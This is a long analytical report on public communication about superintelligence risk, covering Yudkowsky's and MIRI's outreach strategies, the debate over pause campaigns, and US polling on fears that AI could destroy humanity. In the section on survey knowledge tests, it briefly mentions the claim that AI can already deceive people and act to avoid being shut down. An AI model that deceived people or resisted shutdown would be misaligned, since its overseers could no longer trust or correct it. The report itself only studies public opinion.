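Yudkowsky estimated that at least 1,000 people must actually read an article to produce one helpful singularitarian, meaning someone likely to do some work in the early stages. He based this order-of-magnitude estimate on one of his own websites. He expected about ten times as many recruits from an audience already comfortable with radical technology.

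Suppose a general magazine has a million readers. If all of them read an article about the singularity, the rule gives at most 1,000 recruits. If only one in ten reads it, that falls to 100. A science-fiction magazine with 100,000 attentive readers could also produce 1,000 recruits while alarming far fewer people.

This calculation assumes that magazine readers respond like visitors to Yudkowsky's website, many of whom had presumably gone looking for such material. It also assumes that recruits have something to join. By the same calculation, Vinge's 1983 column in *Omni* should have produced hundreds of singularitarians. There is no sign that it did, but Vinge had not asked his readers to do anything.

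The rule also leaves out the other 999,000 readers. Someone recruiting programmers has no use for them, and some of them may become enemies. But they are voters, so for someone who wants a law passed, a small change in their opinions may be worth more than 1,000 recruits.

### How much of the future to show people

Yudkowsky's future shock levels rank audiences by how radical a technological future they are already comfortable with. When people began using the levels to describe what fascinated them, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant to measure what they could "take in stride". People at level 0 are comfortable with everyday technology, and those at level 1 with the latest inventions. Level 2 is typical of science-fiction fans, who are comfortable with very long lives and travel between planets. Level 3 includes nanotechnology and human-level AI. Level 4 is the singularity, with godlike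 machines that Yudkowsky called "Powers".

Yudkowsky's general rule was to avoid taking readers up more than two levels at once. A science-fiction fan at level 2 can hear about the singularity, but a newspaper reader at level 0 shouldn't hear about anything beyond level 2. He also thought that writers can't say much about the singularity if they stay below level 3. That means nobody can explain it to the general public within the limit, and he accepted that a popular campaign might have to make people jump three levels. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* called the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering", but the two-level limit was only a rule of thumb.

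Yudkowsky advised writers addressing newcomers at levels 1 and 2 to include AI and nanotechnology but leave out the Powers. They could present Vinge's idea that nobody can predict what an enhanced mind would do, but should not mention Good's intelligence explosion, the feedback by which such minds might keep improving themselves.

Yudkowsky also advised against tempting people with eternal life or unlimited wealth, because anyone suspicious of technology had learned to see these as unnatural. In *Memetics: The 10 Suggestions* (2000), he told writers to offer knowledge and an end to suffering first. Five years later Kurzweil's best seller promised long life, so Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated the appeal of such promises. He was closer to right in expecting ridicule, as the jokes about the "rapture of the nerds" showed.

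### The honesty rule

A writer who hides the most startling part of what they believe may seem deceptive. Yudkowsky's answer was a rule he called "invariance under the whole story", which lets a writer leave things out or describe them on a smaller scale but requires the reasoning, hopes and fears to be the same in the short version as in the full one. Readers who later learn the rest should not feel that the introduction was a lie. The writer must also believe every statement in it and appeal only to emotions that they themselves think fit to act on.

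Yudkowsky applied the rule to his own beliefs about the future, in which he expected machines to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. In an introduction, he could say vaguely that minds greater than ours would help humanity, and let readers imagine what they could. But he could not describe a few enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, because he did not believe in that future and readers who later learned his actual views would realise this.

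He thought the web made this approach honest because a printed article could now give the address of a fuller account, which could lead to more technical ones. He conceded that in 1990 it would have been hard to argue with the journalists' tradition of presenting the whole idea at once.

The rule is stricter than the standards of most advertising, but it depends on the claim that the mild and extreme versions differ only in scale. People might gladly accept help from very clever humans and still object to a machine that dismantles the planet. Yudkowsky himself estimated that few readers would become involved, so most would be left with a much milder picture than his.

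### Could publicity make things worse?

The Singularity Institute changed its aim long before it tried to reach a different audience. It initially assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making superintelligence safe, according to a strategy update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), as the Singularity Institute is now called. The institute still wanted a few exceptional people to solve a technical problem, and a mass audience seemed useless for that.

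*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in mathematics, argued that publicity could even do harm, because listeners who find one claim incredible think less of the speaker and then of the speaker's other causes. Someone whose warnings of human extinction are not believed therefore makes people less willing to think about extinction, even if everything the speaker says is true. The student thought Yudkowsky was having this effect, partly because of his remarks about how hard he would be to replace. The student suggested that donors withhold money until the institute made its staff more careful.

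The student reported that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, seemed to think that people put off in this way were too irrational to be much help. That might be a defensible way to choose researchers, but it could not work for a public campaign. The student's evidence was also thin, since it came mostly from clever acquaintances. In 2014 the student added a note saying the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute and no longer applied to it.

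The Singularity Institute also worried about its credibility. Its 2011 plan proposed publishing more research to improve its reputation, which would help it raise money and attract talented collaborators. Staff would look for researchers at universities and mathematics competitions. The institute also planned "targeted interactions with the public", such as radio interviews and Yudkowsky's books on rationality, but it hoped the books would reach people who could do technical research. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticized the institute at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, generally agreed that either the complaints were correct or the institute had not answered them clearly in writing.

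A reader asked in *MIRI strategy*, a 2013 post, why the institute had no simple pamphlet or video to persuade ordinary people that AI was dangerous. The reader argued that a convincing explanation could reach a million people, whereas a mathematical discovery is only one discovery. About twenty minutes of conversation had persuaded the reader.

Muehlhauser replied that pamphlets work for charities that dig wells in Africa but not for MIRI, because its ideas are too far from what most people already believe. He guessed that a charity could find five people who would do something useful with 1,000 pamphlets about wells, but that MIRI would need 100,000 pamphlets about AI. At that rate, a million readers would yield 50 recruits, a twentieth of what Yudkowsky's rule gives. MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, which Muehlhauser said "accomplished nothing".

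He also thought that Yudkowsky's early appeals had attracted people who were interested in future technology but not especially good at reasoning. Yudkowsky had found better recruits by writing essays on how to think and a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, so MIRI was distributing the story at leading universities and technology companies. MIRI valued the story for the few readers who became researchers, but it also reached a large audience. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) that hundreds of thousands of people read it, and that he still meets students at MIT who admit privately that it led them to work on AI safety.

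Others in the 2013 discussion wanted to persuade experts first. One suggested winning over senior figures such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, so that younger researchers could work on the problem without ruining their careers. Another, who worked on general AI, asked for a technical argument before any pamphlet, saying that many researchers in the field remained unconvinced. These were sensible priorities for a research institute. But someone replying to Muehlhauser pointed out that a single failed pamphlet is poor evidence about all pamphlets. The original post had proposed testing drafts on educated outsiders and improving them until they worked, and nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

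### The candidate in the coffin

Some transhumanists were eager to go public. When *Time* and *The Daily Show* covered Kurzweil's ideas in 2011, the podcaster Nikola Danaylov announced that transhumanism had become mainstream. But a sympathetic writer at Futurismic doubted whether one in ten people on a British street would recognise the words "transhumanism", "singularity" or "Kurzweil". He also warned that "visibility leads to demonisation", and that reporters would pick a leader for the movement whether or not it had one.

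Public attention soon brought the transhumanist Michael Anissimov both approval and criticism. When he asked his readers to give at least 5 per cent of their income to a network for reducing existential risk, The New Atlantis approved, since interest groups normally work by asking for money. The next day he answered a suggestion that governments might have reason to regulate AI research heavily by writing, "Governments are not going to stop us." The magazine compared his attitude to that of communists who would do anything to reach their goal. Yudkowsky had written much the same about regulation in 2000, when fewer outsiders were reading.

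Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and novelist, founded the Transhumanist Party in 2014 and ran for US president in the 2016 election, mostly to publicize transhumanism, according to Engadget's *What the Transhumanist candidate learned from the election* (2016). In 2015 he travelled from San Francisco to Washington in a bus that looked like a coffin, to persuade people that science could conquer death. Reporters from several major newspapers and magazines rode with him.

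Many of Istvan's natural allies strongly objected to his candidacy. In October 2015, Cannon (2015) published a petition in *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan Istvan Candidacy* accusing him of misrepresenting transhumanism, promoting cultural hostility and acting unilaterally. Istvan had argued that belief in an afterlife distracts people from working to live indefinitely, which probably displeased religious transhumanists. A commentator quoted in Scientific American's *Turned Off by Trump and Clinton?* knew of no transhumanist group that had endorsed him except his own "one-man party", but thought he understood the media well and that serious candidates might move towards some of his policies.

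Communications of the ACM reported that Istvan got 45 votes when he ran again in New Hampshire's Republican primary in 2020. He had not expected to win, and votes are a poor measure of a campaign meant to attract attention. It is harder to tell whether the attention changed anyone's mind. Steve Fuller, a sociologist who supports transhumanism, said in BioEdge's *An uphill battle for transhumanists* that "most people don't believe a word we're saying," even when they find it entertaining.

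### Why MIRI turned to the public

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, after losing hope in its own research. In December 2020, one of its leaders wrote that a programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI started to scale the work back. On April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes this as only ostensibly a joke.

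ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 were then more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median researcher there expected AGI within nine years. If researchers could not make superintelligence safe in time, governments would have to stop companies from building it, because no one else could.

MIRI also found, to its surprise, that people would listen. In March 2023 some prominent figures signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In a *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI systems. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track the sale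 of AI chips and, if necessary, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week.

Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might kill everyone, they said, "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This reaction gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he found it saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. In 2000 he had expected unprepared readers to be frightened and oppose the project. By 2023, when people did react that way, he agreed with them.

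This explains why he could ignore his old limit on future shock. A reader has to accept many strange technologies before wanting to build a superintelligence, but far fewer before wanting to ban it. Even a reader who doubts it is possible loses little by agreeing to a ban, at least until they learn what enforcing the ban would involve.

### Saying all of it

MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers, followed by their advisers. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians are more likely to regulate when voters call for it. It asked governments and AI companies to first prepare an "off-switch", the laws and technical controls they would need to carry out a shutdown once governments were ready for one.

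People had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility. MIRI refused, saying that many organisations were already making the cautious case, some staffed by people who privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Its most important reason was that nobody would take the drastic measures it wanted without hearing the whole argument for them.

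MIRI's strategy partly resembles Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, in which introductory articles would lead to fuller web pages. MIRI proposed a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out. But MIRI now began with the most shocking claim, that everyone would die.

Like Foresight, MIRI did not try to build a mass movement. It left protests to other groups, although some of its staff took part. It also wanted a new spokesperson, because Yudkowsky's time and energy were already stretched and it hoped to avoid depending on one public face.

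### Objections from people who shared the worry

Many people who feared AI disliked the *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, one reader expected the proposal to fail, alienate people and make the field lose credibility with those who wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another recalled the boy who cried wolf and said the public might ignore the next warning if AI advanced for several years and nothing terrible happened.

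The proposed airstrikes caused the most controversy. Yudkowsky had written that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. One commenter said this made sense for someone almost certain of extinction, but was "absolutely insane" for those, like the commenter, who put the chance below 20 per cent. Defenders replied that any serious arms treaty needs enforcement, and pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, so those cases are weak evidence about what would follow a strike on China.

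One forum member showed the article to four friends outside the field. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favoured slowing AI down drastically. Another found the danger intuitive and wanted safeguards, but thought the article was overwrought and its argument skipped steps. Four people are too few to generalise from, but these two reactions suggest that outsiders can accept the warning and still favour measures well short of a worldwide ban.

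MIRI's change of strategy also had critics on its own staff, including Lisa Thiergart, who added a written dissent to the announcement. She argued that MIRI could contribute more through research, and that government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. A commenter warned that if researchers soon appeared to make progress on controlling AI, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI would look wrong and nobody would listen to its other warnings. Someone replying on MIRI's side partly agreed, saying that people should trust MIRI less if it did turn out to be wrong.

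Alexander noticed that both camps believed honesty was also good publicity. Moderates thought a cautious message would keep governments and companies talking to them, while MIRI thought the public was tired of cautious messages. Neither side had much evidence, and each had an obvious motive for believing its own approach worked best.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and that a superintelligence with other goals would kill everyone in pursuing them. They tell a story of how this might happen, then call for an international treaty to ban further progress in AI. Under their proposal, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

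*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) became a *New York Times* best seller, and *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it one of the best books of 2025, according to Apple Books. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, endorsed it. So did Scott Aaronson, who in 2008 had guessed that human-level AI was many centuries away or more. He now wanted everyone who cared about the future to read the book and debate its ideas.

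Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, reminded readers of *The Guardian* that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He did not think this settled the matter, since a person can be overconfident and inconsistent and "still be right". Still, Yudkowsky had used that date to hurry a few allies in a project to build AI, and 25 years later a reviewer could hold it against his warning.

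Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also worried about superintelligence. Alexander recommended the book to ordinary readers but disliked its story, in which a newly invented technique suddenly makes an AI much more capable. He thought each dramatic twist gave readers another chance to dismiss the whole thing as crazy. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objected to people who welcomed the book just because it would draw more attention to the danger. She argued that the demand for a total ban depends on AI leaping from below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to learn from earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares give that leap two sentences in their introduction and barely defend it. Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not depend on a sudden leap.

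If Collier is right, the book falls short of Yudkowsky's own honesty rule, because leaving out a step that the conclusion needs changes the reasoning as well as the scale. The omitted step is also close to the one he advised writers in 2000 to keep from beginners. Alexander thinks a slower and less certain danger is more likely, but he still hesitated to predict that the book would fail. He admits he was completely wrong when he once thought that writing Harry Potter fan fiction was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time.

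Gary Marcus, the expert whom a commenter had wanted MIRI to win over in 2013, also reviewed the book. In his review, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he noted that the physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade and that the *New York Times* likened it to Scientology. He advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss," and put the truth somewhere between those two views.

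## How many people know of these ideas, and how much do they care?

In April 2023, about two in five American adults said they were aware of the AI singularity, and three in five said they had seen, heard or read at least something about AGI. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reported these figures from a sample of 2,203. Two in five adults is about 100 million people, many times the readership of *Omni*.

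It is less clear what those people had heard. Morning Consult defined the singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. This definition leaves out Good's runaway process, Vinge's limit on prediction and Kurzweil's date, and is closest to *The New Yorker*'s "Matrix moment". People also didn't have to explain the idea to count as aware of it. Seven in ten believed that existing AI tools could achieve AGI, but only six in ten had heard anything about it. So at least roughly one person in ten was giving an opinion on something they had first heard of in the questionnaire.

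No pollster seems to have asked Americans about the singularity again since 2023, so it is hard to say whether the word has spread or fallen out of use.

Morning Consult relied on people's own word, and a test of whether they knew what the singularity is would probably produce a figure lower than two in five. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, only 34 per cent correctly chose "large language model", the type of system behind ChatGPT. Even among people who used AI every day, the figure was 41 per cent.

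Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about "hallucination", the term for an AI system making things up. About 47 per cent had heard people say that AI can hallucinate, and 40 per cent said they knew what this meant. A larger share, 53 per cent, had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real. People can't experience the singularity first-hand in this way, so they know of it only from other people's descriptions.

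Almost everyone has now heard of AI. In a June and July 2026 survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76 per cent of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about it and only 5 per cent had heard nothing. Few now think of science fiction first. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), chatbots were the most common answer to the question of which technology came to mind, and 8 per cent of respondents named robots or science fiction. Two in three adults had never used an AI tool in Morning Consult's 2023 survey, compared with 27 per cent in Quinnipiac University's March 2026 survey.

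### How many people think AI could destroy humanity?

The answer is 17, 27, 37, 63 or 73 per cent of Americans, depending on how the pollster asks.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The words "could" and "potentially" make it easy to agree, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can sensibly be somewhat concerned.

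In Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, taken on 13–15 September, 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Together these make 63 per cent, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 per cent saw very little risk or none. That headline overstates the poll's findings, since a person who calls a risk moderate is not necessarily terrified.

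The remaining figure, 27 per cent, is the share of registered voters who told The Argument, an American magazine, that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that the magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. This is the most useful of the five figures for judging belief, because calling extinction likely commits a respondent to a view. It is also several months older than the September polls, taken just after the heads of leading AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown.

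Few people seem to accept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, the mechanism that is supposed to make AI so dangerous. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. The survey gave people definitions instead of asking what they had heard. "Expert-level AI" was roughly what this report calls AGI, and "Superhuman AI" was roughly superintelligence. The description of Superhuman AI included a short version of Good's idea, saying that the step from Expert-level AI might take only months or even weeks. Majorities expected companies to develop both kinds of AI, but few thought the first would quickly lead to the second.

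People who build AI expect faster progress than the public does. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91 per cent of the company's staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about its future, for which people have to rely on scenarios.

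Fear that AI will end humanity has grown since 2023, mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Hope like Kurzweil's is also common. Two-thirds of Eom and colleagues' respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity "push beyond its current limits", and 59 per cent agreed that it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, so many must have agreed with both.

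### How the question changes the answer

Support for a pause in AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. Bryson Gillette asked people to rate several policies separately, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. When Politico's pollsters made people choose between pausing and continuing, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

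These results are compatible, because many people will accept a pause if a poll offers nothing milder, but prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. A campaign for a worldwide ban can therefore quote a majority for a pause, but it can't assume that this majority would reject a compromise.

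Survey results also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the answer in between. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good. In an NBC News poll from about the same time, 57 per cent said the costs of AI outweigh the benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

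So the negative share is similar in all three polls, but the positive share nearly quadruples when people have no middle answer to choose. A critic of AI can cite Pew to say that pessimists outnumber optimists by more than five to one, while a defender can cite Quinnipiac to put the ratio well under two to one. The middle option doesn't explain every difference between polls, though. Annenberg also offered one when it asked about AI's impact on the United States over ten years, and 35 per cent chose it. Yet only 39 per cent expected a negative impact, 13 points below Pew's figure for concern, possibly because some people feel uneasy about AI but still expect it to turn out fairly well.

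Roser included only surveys that selected people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. To show why, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed. People who answer carelessly or as a joke can greatly inflate the share giving a rare and extreme answer. This is a reason to be cautious about the 17 per cent who told Politico's online pollsters that the destruction of humanity was almost certain.

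Common answers are less vulnerable. In May 2026, 71 per cent of people in an Economist/YouGov poll, which used an opt-in panel, thought AI was progressing too quickly (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). In late September, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, and 64 per cent said "too fast", while only 8 per cent said too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The two polls differ by seven points but support the same conclusion.

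A survey's sponsor also has some influence on the results, because it decides what to ask and which answers to add together. The most quotable result in Bryson Gillette's report is that 64 per cent of adults are "not bought in" to Superhuman AI. This combines 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it with a larger group who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. That larger group might be quite easy to satisfy. The description that people read did, though, give both the hoped-for benefits and the feared risks.

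Independent pollsters often get results similar to those of advocacy groups on the less drastic questions. The AI Policy Institute, which tries to persuade the public and policymakers that action on AI is urgent, polled likely voters in February and announced the results under the headline *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026). Quinnipiac, a university pollster, later found that 91 per cent of Americans thought guardrails for AI were important, and that 86 per cent would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

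Bryson Gillette also reports that the more people know about AI, the more cautious they are. Of those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 72 per cent were not bought in to Superhuman AI, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. However, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually favourable to AI. Part of the first result may come from the test. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes those things has a reason to be cautious.

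### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

These three figures come from the same people, so they can be combined. If 27 per cent thought extinction likely, and 25 per cent thought so but left AI out of their top two issues, then about 2 per cent both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction. The other 4 per cent who ranked AI that highly came from the 73 per cent who did not expect extinction, and made up about 5 per cent of that group. Both results are approximate because of rounding, but people who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly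 more likely to treat it as a leading issue than people who did not.

In The Argument's poll, voters could name two issues, and about 6 per cent chose AI. By comparison, 18 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's single most important problem in December 1983, just after the television film *The Day After* aired.

Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. The magazine's own poll offers some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where workers already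 have the most contact with AI. The comparison is less helpful for extinction, which would leave no voters to react, so a smaller disaster would have to change opinion first.

People may also leave AI out of their top two because they don't see what politics can do about it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent said they trusted neither party to handle AI well. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed one of the respondents, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. He said that people relate to *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he said he could do nothing to control AI. Theusch seems to care about AI, although the headline on Jain's article says that such voters "don't care".

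Another possibility is that many people who say they fear AI are not thinking of extinction. Eom and colleagues asked people how risky AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves. Almost 49 per cent chose one of the two highest answers for society, compared with 35 per cent for the average American and 24 per cent for themselves. A superintelligence that killed everyone would be as dangerous to the respondents as to anyone else, so about half of those who saw a high risk to society must have had something else in mind or not applied the thought to themselves.

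When pollsters ask about particular harms, people worry most about familiar ones. In the Annenberg surveys, 69 per cent expected AI to harm personal privacy, 61 per cent children's safety online and 58 per cent jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of voters in an April 2026 Fox News poll said AI hurts privacy and 56 per cent said it hurts job creation. Annenberg's list did not include extinction, so its results don't show where extinction would rank.

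Two other polls come closer. Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose AI agents doing so on their own. Bryson Gillette asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI. Sixty-six per cent called human extinction a good reason, and the same share said so of AI becoming impossible to control. The figure was 65 per cent for power becoming concentrated in the hands of whoever creates the technology, and at least 61 per cent for each of the other risks. Either people consider extinction about as good a reason as the others, or they answered all six questions out of the same general unease. The second explanation seems more likely, since 23 per cent called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop Superhuman AI, though some of them may have misread a question with a "not"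 in it.

Opinion about data centres has changed much faster than opinion about AI as a whole. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. People's use of AI made little difference to their views on data centres. Sixty per cent of heavy users opposed local data centres, as did 64 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month, although the non-users were almost twice as likely to expect AI to be bad for the country.

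A person can thus like ChatGPT and still oppose a data centre nearby. General opinion of AI held steady while people changed their minds about data centres, which they could picture being built near them. The Annenberg surveys do not measure how many of these opponents would attend a council meeting, or whether they would put data centres ahead of the cost of living when they vote.

### One figure for each step

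The surveys supply a figure for four of the five steps from hearing of an idea to acting on it.

| Step | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hear of it | About 40% were aware of the AI singularity | Morning Consult, US adults, April 2023 |
| Think it possible | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico's poll, in The Express Tribune, US adults, September 2026 |
| Care about it | 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University, US adults, September 2026 |
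| Rank it above other concerns | 6% put AI among their top two issues | Jain, registered voters, May–June 2026 |
| Act on it | No figure | None of these polls counted letters, donations or marchers |

Each percentage in the table is a share of everyone in the sample, so multiplying the four together doesn't give the share of Americans who reach the fourth step. Multiplying would work only if each figure were the share of people at one step who go on to the next, as in the earlier example where half went on each time. The 6 per cent who ranked AI highly are already 6 per cent of all the voters, and multiplying by the earlier figures would wrongly reduce that to about 1 per cent.

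The figures in the table also rise before they fall. More people saw at least a moderate risk to human survival than had heard of the singularity, and still more were concerned about such a threat. If each row counted only people from the row before, the figures could only go down. They rise because the questions concern different things. A person can fear extinction without knowing the word "singularity", and a person who ranks AI among their top issues may be thinking only of jobs. Three years and a great deal of news also separate the first row from the third, and registered voters are not the same population as adults.

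Only The Argument's poll gives percentages that can properly be multiplied, and only for one link in the sequence. In that poll, 27 per cent thought extinction likely and about 7 per cent of those people ranked AI highly, so 2 per cent did both. To measure the whole sequence, researchers would have to ask the same people all the questions and then find out how those people acted, as Klandermans and Oegema did with the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles.

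## How did superintelligence become a public campaign after 2022?

Pollsters have no figure for how many people take the last step and act on an idea, but campaigners have been counting signatures, volunteers and marchers since 2023. ChatGPT's release made their work easier because they no longer had to describe a machine that nobody had seen when they warned about superintelligence. They could point to a program on the listener's own phone and ask what it might be able to do in a few years.

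### Two appeals in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Anyone could try GPT-4, so readers had at least a rough idea of which systems the pause would cover. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading laboratory agreed to pause.

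In late May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for any specific action, so the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the March letter, could sign it without stopping their work.

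Officials listened because of who had signed the statement. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded within two weeks with proposals for governing AI worldwide. He said the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it". Fisher and Severini complain that he treated the statement as the agreed view of experts, when AI researchers disagreed about whether AGI would do good or harm, and even about whether it would change society much. The complaint is fair, but Guterres could hardly ignore the makers of a product when they compared it to nuclear war.

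### Groups that wanted people to turn up

Neither text came with an organisation that signatories could join. In 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a worldwide pause until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely. According to Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI's British branch, only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, came to the branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

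That October PauseAI announced a protest in seven places in six countries. In its invitation, *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*, the group told people who worried about AI that money could not replace turning up in person, and promised drinks afterwards. The group planned to protest on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding an international summit on AI safety.

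Another new group, ControlAI, spent more on advertising. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) describes one organisation's "small-scale" billboards in London before the summit and mentions that ControlAI was running bigger campaigns there. ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. It later concentrated on lobbying legislators. According to the *Guardian*, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems by December 2025.

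StopAI, founded in the San Francisco area in 2024, used civil disobedience to campaign for a permanent ban on AGI. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them. In September 2025 one of its founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic.

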